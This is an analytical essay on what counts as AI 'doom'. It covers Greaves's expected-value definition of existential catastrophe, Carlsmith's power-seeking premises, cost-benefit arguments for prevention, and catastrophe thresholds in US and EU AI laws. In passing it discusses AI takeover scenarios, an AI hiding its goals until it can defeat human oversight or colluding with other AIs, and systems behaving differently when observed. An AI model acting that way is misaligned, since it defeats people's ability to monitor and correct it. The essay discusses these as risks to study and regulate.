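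The definition also implies that the death of every human is not always an existential catastrophe, which is awkward for anyone warning the public about AI. Greaves accepts that if an AI without feelings wiped out humanity but then created large numbers of beings with very good lives, this need not be an existential catastrophe. Most people who fear AI doom would not be reassured that other beings with good lives might replace their children. An impartial measure of the future leaves out part of what they fear, which is a good reason to keep a separate word for human extinction.

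Greaves next considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the actual value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This definition covers tyranny and permanent collapse as well as extinction. But nobody living through such an event could be sure that it qualified. A dictatorship that looked permanent might fall after ten years, and so turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe.

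Judging events by their actual results also has the strange implication that helping someone cross the road could count as an existential catastrophe. Your help slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later those changes could lead to a permanent totalitarian takeover that destroys most of the future's value.

Greaves calls this "arguably a little strange" but does not think it refutes the definition. It would not follow that anyone should have spent enormous resources keeping you off that road, because refusing to help could just as easily have led to disaster. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself, as we count the drownings in a tsunami, would avoid the verdict, but it would also exclude cases the definition needs to include, such as extinction and permanent tyranny, because most of their harm comes later too. A more promising approach is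 to require that the loss be reasonably predictable, which leads to expected value.

**Loss of expected value.** The expected value of the future is the average value of the ways it might go, weighted by their probabilities. Let *V* be that value before an event, *V*(event) its value given the event, and *V*(extinction) its value if humanity died out at once and painlessly. An event is then an existential catastrophe if

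*V* − *V*(event) > α × (*V* − *V*(extinction))

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but considers 50% reasonable too. To see what the choice does, set the expected value of the future at 100 beforehand and at 0 after extinction. Assume that a failed recovery or a lasting tyranny is also worth 0, and that the future is large enough for the immediate deaths to make little difference to the total.

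| Event | Expected value afterwards | Share lost | Existential if α is 50%? | Existential if α is 90%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% die, with a 90% chance of recovery | 90 | 10% | No | No |
| 99% die, with a 30% chance of recovery | 30 | 70% | Yes | No |
| Nobody dies, but a tyranny takes over with a 1% chance of ever falling | 1 | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |

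The tyranny is Greaves's example, a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch". It counts as an existential catastrophe from the day it takes over, even though nobody can be certain it will last. If people later overthrew it, Greaves would call this an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Cotton-Barratt's term for an equally large change for the better.

Greaves's definition avoids the problem that no one can observe at the time whether a loss is permanent, but it makes warnings harder to check. Caplan and Yudkowsky can settle their bet by looking for living humans on the Earth's surface. If they had bet on an existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense, they would have had to agree on how likely a new regime was to fall and how good the future had looked before it took over.

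They would also have had to agree on what evidence to use. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. When they learn the truth, their estimate of the future's value collapses, so a definition based only on drops in that estimate would count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith notices a similar problem, which is that learning the universe was much smaller than we had thought could also count.

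Greaves's solution, which she calls counterfactual imaging, is to ask what would happen if the event occurred, while leaving unchanged whatever the event does not cause. Discovering that the dictatorship is permanent does not make it permanent, so the discovery is only evidence of a catastrophe. The result still depends on how the takeover is described. The event "a dictatorship takes over" might reduce the expected value of the future only moderately, if most dictatorships fall, while "a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove takes over" reduces it to almost nothing. The same would be true of an AI takeover that looked reversible but was not.

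Bostrom and Ord both speak of potential rather than expected value, and Greaves asks what the difference could be. If potential means the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship with the escape hatch has destroyed none of it, because a 1% chance of a wonderful future remains. Carlsmith says an excellent future stays "open" to a totalitarian regime or a powerful AI in the sense that jumping out of a window is open to him, although he won't do it.

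Ord mentions another way to measure potential in a footnote, by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy, but leaves the question to future work. Greaves rejects this measure because permanent tyrannies are frightening precisely when we don't expect humanity to follow anything like the best policy. She concludes that losing "potential", properly understood, is the same as losing expected value.

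Greaves keeps the word "permanent" because of one last case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, then dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves thinks we might exclude the case because the realistic dangers are not like this. On her preferred definition, an existential catastrophe therefore has to permanently destroy much of humanity's expected value. The exclusion keeps attention on likely cases and is not a judgment about how bad the torture would be. Someone with a suffering-focused view could consistently think the sadist's century worse than extinction and still agree that it was not an existential catastrophe in this sense.

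### Carlsmith's premise about losing control

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research on AI risk among other causes. It breaks the case for concern into six claims about what will happen by 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand the value of power | 65% |
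| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems that people deploy seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

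Together these give a probability of about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022. No step includes a death toll. He lists biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the ways an AI might defeat humanity, but also says that it could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. A single AI would not have to rule the world either, since, as he observes, chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human rules it today.

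Leaving out the last premise would raise the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. But the claim that losing control would be a disaster for the future depends entirely on that premise, and Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought about it very much. His main doubt is that the AI systems might create a good future by themselves, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds end up with similar goals that are objectively right. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason for optimism, because if you program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to see that it should try to win.

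He takes some other possibilities more seriously. Powerful AIs might have strategic reasons to cooperate with weaker agents, they might be conscious and enjoy their existence, or they might share some human values because developers had partly succeeded in instilling them. Someone who found these hopes convincing might give the last premise 50%, which would reduce the original total to 2.7% without changing the chance that humanity loses control. A reader who thinks disempowerment is bad in itself, however well the AIs behave, would give the premise nearly 100%.

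Carlsmith objects to humanity losing power without anyone choosing it, before people understand what is at stake. He does not argue that humans have a right to rule for ever, and he allows that some AI systems might deserve moral concern or even political rights, and that sharing power with them might be the right path. His objection is close to Bostrom's argument for keeping options open. It also explains why a takeover by a benevolent AI might still be a catastrophe, judged by its prospects at the time, because humanity would be staking everything on values it had failed to control.

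Disempowerment also comes in degrees. *Levels of Doom* proposes that in a truly good future, people who wanted to could direct their own growth into far more capable beings, with no fixed limit on how much they mattered. In a lesser future, AIs would allow them only "ornamental" roles or would not let them develop at all. People who already feel powerless might not mind an ornamental role, but permanent disempowerment would end everyone's ability to join with others and replace a government.

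### Keeping the outcomes apart

Sienicki and Sienicki assess irreversible collapse separately from extinction and permanent disempowerment. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never regain the capacities they need for a viable civilisation. (A successful recovery need not restore today's institutions or technology.) A disaster can cause one of these outcomes without the others. For example, after a war that killed billions, AI systems might rebuild the cities and feed the survivors but never return control to them, leaving humanity permanently disempowered even though civilisation had recovered.

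The endpoints overlap, so adding their probabilities can overstate the chance of at least one occurring. If a hazard carried a 10% chance of each of the three endpoints, the chance of at least one could range from 10%, if they always occurred together, to 30%, if no two ever did.

Sienicki and Sienicki differ from Greaves on when to call something an existential catastrophe. They insist that a low chance of recovery is not the same as an irreversible loss, so they would call the dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling a very probable existential catastrophe, while Greaves would call it an actual one. Greaves's usage suits someone deciding how hard to resist a takeover, because only the odds are known at that point. Sienicki and Sienicki's usage is better for a historian, or for anyone who has to judge afterwards whether a prediction came true.

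Governments have so far concentrated on a related idea, loss of control over AI. In a review of 130 works for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to compare. They distinguish "bounded" loss of control, whose damage people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible. Their example of the strict kind is human extinction, the outcome in four of the 12 scenarios.

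This distinction makes recovery central, as Bostrom and Ord do, but it doesn't settle whether a peaceful takeover would be doom. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out because of its "uncertain nature". They also used a single dollar figure, each scenario's economic cost, to estimate both its severity and its persistence. Their chart therefore can't show a scenario as permanent but mild, which is where a prosperous but disempowered humanity might belong. An economy run by AI could grow very fast while the people who benefited from it lost all influence over it.

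### A flourishing Solar System

Suppose AI systems took the rest of the reachable universe but left humanity the Solar System, where billions of people lived long, happy lives, governed themselves and could do whatever they liked except expand. This could well be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity would have permanently lost almost all the space, matter and energy it might have used.

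Many people find this absurd. Nobody in that world would be dead, oppressed or poor, so it seems perverse to put it in the same category as the murder of everyone on Earth. Critics argue that people judge the future against what they have now, so failing to inherit a galaxy they never expected to own is not a disaster in the way that losing their home is. They also object to the word "existential", because people who call a war existential for a country mean that it threatens to destroy the country, not that it might limit its growth. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* raises a similar difficulty with Bostrom's word "terminal", which most readers would take to mean the end of humanity, although he also applies it to events that humanity survives.

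Defenders of the broad definition reply that people can suffer a real loss of something they never owned. A child kept out of school may be no worse off than the day before, but has still lost a better life. As far as anyone knows, no other civilisation is about to claim the nearby galaxies, so humanity's prospect of using them is not pure fantasy. Also, the word "extinction" already covers everyone dying. If "existential catastrophe" meant the same thing, there would be no term for the wider class of outcomes that Bostrom wanted people to consider before making irreversible decisions.

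The critics are right that the two outcomes should not share a name in ordinary conversation, but the broader category is still worth having, as its defenders argue. Both points favour using separate terms, with separate probabilities for extinction, permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe. *Levels of Doom* recommends something similar because vague terms let people retreat to an easier claim. Someone who mainly fears extinction may defend only the claim that AI threatens humanity's potential. Someone who welcomes AI successors may talk about abundance and avoid the question of who would be in charge.

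### How much loss is drastic?

Splitting the terms doesn't settle how much potential humanity must lose before the loss is "drastic". Stix and colleagues looked for a numerical definition of existential catastrophe and found none. Greaves offers 50% and 90% only as examples, and she thinks some vagueness is appropriate because the concept itself is vague.

On Bostrom's figures, a civilisation that flourished but never left the Solar System would fall below any threshold that one might seriously propose. His conservative estimate of 10^16 future lives assumes a billion people at a time on Earth for another billion years. The reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life, or about 10^32 lives of a hundred years each. If people stayed on Earth for ever, only one in 10^16 of those possible lives would be lived. Using the rest of the Solar System would raise that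 fraction, but not enough to reach such a threshold.

Doubts about space travel do not change the result much. Even if humanity had only a one-in-a-million chance of settling the universe, the expected number of lives would be 10^26, and a billion years on Earth would account for only one ten-billionth of that number.

Raising the threshold for a "drastic" loss to above 99.999% makes things worse. The flourishing Earth would still count as an existential catastrophe, but the miserable dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would not, because it would preserve 1% of the expected future. If we simply add up lives, the dictatorship is about a hundred trillion times better than the flourishing Earth. No threshold can reverse that ranking, so anyone who finds it absurd must reject something other than the threshold.

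The obvious assumption to question is that the future's value grows in proportion to the number of lives in it, which Greaves's formula doesn't require. Someone might hold that most of what makes the future worth having, such as knowledge, justice, friendship and art, would already exist in a thriving Solar System, and that the galaxies would add perhaps a fifth of the total value. Losing the galaxies would then be a 20% loss, well short of drastic, while the dictatorship would still mean losing nearly everything. A classical utilitarian cannot accept this valuation and must regard losing the galaxies as almost as bad as extinction.

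Another option is to drop fractions and compare the outcome with history. A future might avoid the label if it were many times better than the best centuries humanity has known, however far it fell short of what was possible. The flourishing Solar System would pass this test, and extinction, permanent collapse and the dictatorship would fail it. The multiple would be as arbitrary as Greaves's α, and how much an AI had taken would not affect the result. But the test would match what most people seem to mean when they say that humanity's future has been lost.

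## The case that a limited catastrophe is enough to justify concern

A government can decide whether to regulate AI without settling what counts as doom. If AI might help someone kill ten thousand people, that is a good reason to spend money and pass laws to prevent it. Someone who holds this view need only believe that AI can deserve serious attention without threatening humanity's survival or its long-term future.

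### What goes wrong when extinction is the test

If the case for controls on AI rests entirely on extinction, its supporters have to show that an AI could kill even people on remote islands and in submarines, and an opponent can defeat it by showing that a few thousand people would survive. The two sides could argue about this for years without discussing whether an AI could kill a million people, which would be much easier and would still be among the worst disasters in history.

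In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the typical American thought extinction was much less likely than it would have to be to deserve the highest priority. A campaign that relied on extinction alone would have to persuade people either that the danger is several times greater than they think or that they should act on a much lower probability.

The argument that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed can justify too much. Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that if a government accepted it, almost any sacrifice by people now alive would be worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. The government might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, pay scientists large salaries to stay out of slightly risky fields, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all. They say the argument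 "overshoots" because no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep its voters' support.

That is a problem for one argument about extinction, which many people who fear extinction don't rely on. Someone can think the end of humanity would be especially terrible, perhaps because it would be a betrayal of what earlier generations built, and still limit what the living should give up to prevent it. Talk of extinction may also move voters who would find a cost-benefit table dull or repellent. But a government still needs some way to decide how much to spend, and it helps to know how much spending the interests of people now alive can justify.

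### The cost-benefit argument

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose a million people would each pay $10 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in a million. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so economists would say that the value of a statistical life is $10 million. They estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by studying how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

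The same method gives a value for making a disaster slightly less likely. The table assumes $10 million per life and a measure that lowers the disaster's probability by one in a million.

| Deaths in the disaster | Lives saved on average | Value of the measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.00005 | $500 |
| 1 million | 1 | $10 million |
| 820 million | 820 | $8.2 billion |
| 8.2 billion | 8,200 | $82 billion |

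The value of preventing a disaster rises in proportion to the number of people it would kill, and extinction adds nothing beyond those deaths, because the method gives no weight to people who might live later. A measure against a disaster that would kill a million people can also be worth $82 billion, but it has to lower the probability by 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.0001 for a disaster that would kill everyone.

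The $82 billion figure depends on whose lives count and how much those people would pay to reduce the risk. It applies an American price to everyone on Earth, although people in poorer countries could not afford to pay as much for the same reduction. If the United States counted only its own 330 million or so residents, preventing the same extinction risk would be worth about $3.3 billion. The method also works only for small changes in risk. Applied to certain extinction, it multiplies $10 million by 8.2 billion people and gives $82 quadrillion, which is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year and more than anyone could pay.

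Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the usual 10% of humanity, and estimate that the measures would lower its probability over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation has four steps:

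1. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, if the world has 9 billion. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
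4. If the government pays all the costs now and gets the whole benefit in ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

So the measures pass the test even on assumptions chosen to make that difficult. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

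The argument's weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand versions of our world that fit what we know, and argue that these measures would surely prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of them. That claim is modest, but someone who thinks that treaties and safety research achieve nothing will reject it.

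Their estimate of the total danger also mixes mass death with existential catastrophe, which need not kill anyone. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. But Ord's figure for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe. If half of that 10% involved permanent disempowerment without mass death, the total would fall to about 12%. The $646 billion would not change, since it depends on how much the measures reduce the risk, not on the initial risk, but a smaller danger would leave less to reduce.

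The calculation shows that the case for prevention does not depend on extinction or future generations. But it counts only disasters that kill more than half of humanity, so it does not show that a limited catastrophe is enough to justify concern. For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley also make a case based on a smaller disaster that has already happened. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost.

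AI has no comparable record of past catastrophes, but we can use the same figures to work out how much a safety programme would have to achieve. Shulman and Thornley think AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion over the decade. On their cautious assumptions, that would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people by about one in 65,000. If the only danger were an AI disaster that killed a million Americans, the programme would have to lower its probability by about one in 360. That is a much larger reduction, but someone who put the chance of such a disaster at a few per cent could reasonably expect the programme to achieve it.

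A disaster that killed 50 Americans could not justify the programme, since even preventing it with certainty would be worth only $350 million. The risk of such a disaster would still justify millions of dollars of precautions, which is roughly how governments treat the risk of a plane crash. Governments therefore have good reason to act on limited catastrophes, but the size of the response should depend on how many people might die and how likely that is.

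### Where most of the expected deaths lie

Whether small or large disasters deserve more effort depends on how much rarer the large ones are. The death tolls of some kinds of event, including wars, roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of more than *x* deaths is proportional to *x* to the power −*a*. Shulman and Thornley mention such curves as one way to estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened.

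The exponent *a* measures how quickly larger disasters become rare. If *a* is 0.5, disasters ten times as large are about 3.2 times as rare. Since each kills ten times as many people, they cause about 3.2 times as many deaths on average. If *a* is 1, disasters ten times as large are ten times as rare, so they cause the same number of deaths on average as the smaller ones. If *a* is 1.5, they are about 32 times as rare, and the smaller disasters cause most of the deaths. In general, the expected deaths from disasters that kill between *x* and 10*x* people are proportional to *x* to the power 1 − *a*.

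The next table applies this to disasters that kill between 50 people and 8.2 billion.

| Value of *a* | Expected deaths from disasters killing 50 to 1 million | From 1 million to 820 million | From 820 million to 8.2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1% | 31% | 68% |
| 1 | 52% | 35% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

When *a* is 1, the first column is largest only because it covers a much wider range of sizes. Changing *a* from 0.5 to 1.5 reverses the answer. For AI, there are no past disasters of the larger sizes from which to estimate *a*.

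AI disasters also may not follow a single curve. A power law describes the sizes of many events produced in broadly the same way. A terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help, a power grid shut down by a faulty system and an AI's attempt to seize control have little in common, and each kind of disaster could have its own pattern of sizes.

An AI takeover that killed billions might come after many small incidents but hardly any disasters of intermediate size. Shulman and Thornley point out that AI systems pursuing the wrong goals have done little harm so far because people could shut them down or retrain them. A much more capable system would have reason to behave well and hide its goals until it could defeat any human response, perhaps together with other AIs. In that case, a curve fitted to the small incidents would badly underestimate the danger.

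The curve could also overstate the risk of large disasters, since they might become rarer if governments tightened controls after each small one. And any curve based on today's systems would go out of date as the systems became more capable.

Even a small chance of human extinction can account for most of the expected deaths from AI. A 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths, about as many as eight disasters that each killed a million people. Anyone who accepts a probability near that should probably conclude that most of the expected deaths come from the worst outcomes, even without counting future generations. The people who emphasise limited catastrophes would then be wrong about where most of the danger lies, but right that smaller disasters justify precautions too, just as plane crashes justify inspecting aircraft even though heart disease kills far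 more people.

### The thresholds in laws and company policies

Legislators have set their thresholds for catastrophe far below the loss of most of humanity. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, share a definition of "catastrophic risk", according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Both laws define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

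The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human intervention to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws exclude harm from information that is easy to find elsewhere, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

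Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that largely adopts the states' definition of catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, also largely adopts that definition, keeping the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but adding help with cyber weapons.

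The federal proposals were still far from becoming law in the autumn of 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators from both parties were preparing a separate bill (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Its negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and their draft would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). On 19 November, the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the outline of another bipartisan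 bill (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Rule | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One | Serious harm to property or the environment | Law |
| California SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Law |
| New York RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Law |
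| FRONTIER Act, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | House bill |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Company policy |

OpenAI set a much higher threshold. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing and protecting its most capable models, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In a policy framework for the US federal government, OpenAI's rival Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with California's.

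If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, California's threshold of 50 deaths is equivalent to $500 million, which is fairly close to its threshold for damage. OpenAI's figures are further apart. Two thousand deaths would be equivalent to $20 billion, a small fraction of the "hundreds of billions" in its policy, so a disaster that only destroyed wealth would have to be much worse to count as severe than one that killed people.

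The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harms. Its term "systemic risk", which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. A model that manipulated voters across Europe might present a systemic risk without injuring anyone, but it would fall outside the American definitions unless it also led to injuries or property damage on the required scale.

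The Act also requires the developers of these models to report serious incidents, which can include a single death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of rights. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends on how regulators read the definition of a serious incident. Read literally, the definition covers incidents that lead to harm, so it might not cover an AI that escaped its developer's control but was caught before it did any damage. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and LawAI thinks this legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Europe's threshold of one death is lower than California's, but it could still miss the near-accidents that would be most useful for preventing something worse.

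### Why the legal trigger is so far below doom

A law that applied only to extinction could not be enforced afterward, because no courts would be left. It would need a standard that people can apply to a model before anyone has died. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that California's catastrophic-risk standard meets this need, because it sets a definite duty against which courts and regulators can judge developers.

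The figure of 50 deaths defines the kind of danger that developers must look for, and the law applies before any such deaths occur. In California, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which matters because a dangerous system could escape or do harm before release.

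Developers usually can't tell in advance how many people a dangerous ability would kill. If a model gives expert help to someone making a biological weapon, the death toll depends on the pathogen, the attacker's skill and the speed of the public health response, so the same help might contribute to 60 deaths or 60 million. If the threshold for concern were a million deaths, a developer could argue that its model would probably cause only a few thousand, and nobody could easily prove otherwise. That argument would fail with a threshold of 50, because a few thousand deaths would still exceed it.

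Both states also require reports of some incidents in which nobody dies. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. California allows 15 days for such reports and New York allows 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Gluck, the state laws count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or loss of property. The House bill drops that condition, so a large developer would have to report a model that escaped even if it did no damage. Someone worried only about extinction would have as much reason to want these reports as someone worried about 50 deaths.

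The laws set a low death threshold but cover relatively few models, because their limit of 10^26 calculations leaves out many smaller models that could help someone kill 50 people. The Center for Data Innovation notes that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one may miss dangerous ones. Anthropic recommends a lower limit of 10^25 and notes that dangerous models may need less computing power over time. Focusing on the largest models would be odd if legislators cared only about disasters just above the threshold. It makes more sense if they also feared much larger disasters and used 50 deaths as a convenient starting point.

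A low threshold is easier to defend when the duties attached to it are light. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations, which are small sums for such large companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the strictest state proposals failed and that those that became law largely match what companies already do. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

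If governments gain the power to block models, as the Senate negotiators proposed, they will need to distinguish more carefully between smaller and larger disasters. A small chance of 60 deaths may justify publishing a risk assessment but not banning a model that doctors use to save thousands of lives. To address this, the House bill would have independent organisations, licensed by the government, assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering both "probability and magnitude".

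This is very close to the cost-benefit argument. At $10 million per life, a one-in-10,000 chance of 60 deaths has an expected cost of $60,000, which the benefits of almost any useful product would outweigh. The same chance of 8.2 billion deaths has an expected cost of $8.2 trillion. Both dangers exceed the threshold of 50 deaths, but an assessor who took magnitude seriously would treat them very differently.

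### Whether a low threshold distracts from the worst outcomes

Critics of low thresholds worry that they make the word "catastrophic" too broad. Shulman and Thornley use "global catastrophe" for at least 5 billion deaths, while California uses "catastrophic risk" for anything above 50. A company could truthfully say it had reduced catastrophic risk after addressing only dangers near the lower threshold. People might also stop taking warnings of catastrophe seriously if most of them concerned expensive cyberattacks that hurt nobody.

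The other worry is that safety researchers are scarce, and a team that spends a month on small accidents can't spend it on preventing extinction. Eliminating a 1% chance of an accident that kills 50 people saves half a life on average, while lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,200. A company that treated these as equally important because both risks are called "catastrophic" would be making a serious mistake.

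Defenders of low thresholds reply that many safeguards help prevent both limited and existential catastrophes. Protecting a model from theft keeps it away from groups that want to kill hundreds of people and from groups that want to kill everybody. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is useful at either scale, as are systems that detect a model deceiving its developer. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that funded every measure that passed a cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. They add that their calculation understates the value of these measures because it leaves out the smaller disasters the measures would prevent.

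This overlap also makes political alliances possible. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for one set of measures, including binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed the letter alongside the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about human extinction. People with different fears can therefore want the same law, though the letter is not evidence that the law would work equally well against each danger.

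The reply is convincing for misuse and theft, but less so for a takeover. A hospital can protect its computers against AI-assisted attacks without making it harder for a superintelligent system to seize power, and research on controlling systems far more capable than their overseers might do nothing to stop next year's cyberattacks. Shulman and Thornley recognise a similar gap in their own proposal. Refuges that would help civilisation rebuild after a disaster offer little to most people now alive, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would probably not justify funding them. They suggest that governments spend only as much on refuges as present citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future.

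Success in preventing small incidents can also be misleading. Shulman and Thornley cite cases in which AI systems behaved differently under observation to avoid a penalty. If developers corrected every failure they could see, the system might become safe, or it might become better at hiding its aims, and the number of incidents would fall either way. A regulator who cared only about limited catastrophes might be satisfied with that record, but one who feared a takeover would want to know why the failures had stopped.

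The American definitions would miss some outcomes that other people call doom even if their thresholds were lowered to one death. If people gradually handed over their institutions to AI and permanently lost the ability to take them back, there might never be a single incident with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The exception for lawful federal activity leaves another gap. If the US military lawfully gave an AI system a role in launching nuclear weapons, the state laws and the House bill probably would not cover the danger of the three detonations. Shulman and Thornley recommend a separate commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, which would address that danger directly.

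## Whether a few nuclear detonations would count

If nuclear bombs hit three cities and killed a million people in each, the death toll would be 60,000 times California's threshold for a catastrophe, but more than 99.9% of humanity would still be alive. Whether that amounts to doom depends partly on where the bombing stops. It might stop after one to five detonations, or it might grow into a regional war, for instance between India and Pakistan, or a full exchange between the United States and Russia, which hold about 11,000 of the world's roughly 12,500 warheads, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh.

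### Deaths from blast and from hunger

The famine estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh reports come from a team that combined climate, crop and fishery models to work out how much food each country would have in the second year after a war. The table uses that team's figures. A kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

| Size of war | Direct deaths | Famine deaths if the climate cools and trade stops | Share of humanity |
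| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One to five detonations | 0.2–2.5 million | Not modelled | 0.003–0.04% |
| India and Pakistan, 100 bombs of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 0.4–4% |
| India and Pakistan, 500 bombs of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 2–40% |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 bombs of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 5–85% |

For the wars, the lower share counts only people killed directly by the bombs, and the higher one adds those who starve. The team used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so the same number of deaths would be a smaller share of today's 8.2 billion. The first row is an extrapolation, and its round million deaths per city is high for a typical target, since each bomb in the team's India–Pakistan wars directly kills between 210,000 and 510,000 people on average. A large bomb over the centre of a very big city could still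 kill more than a million.

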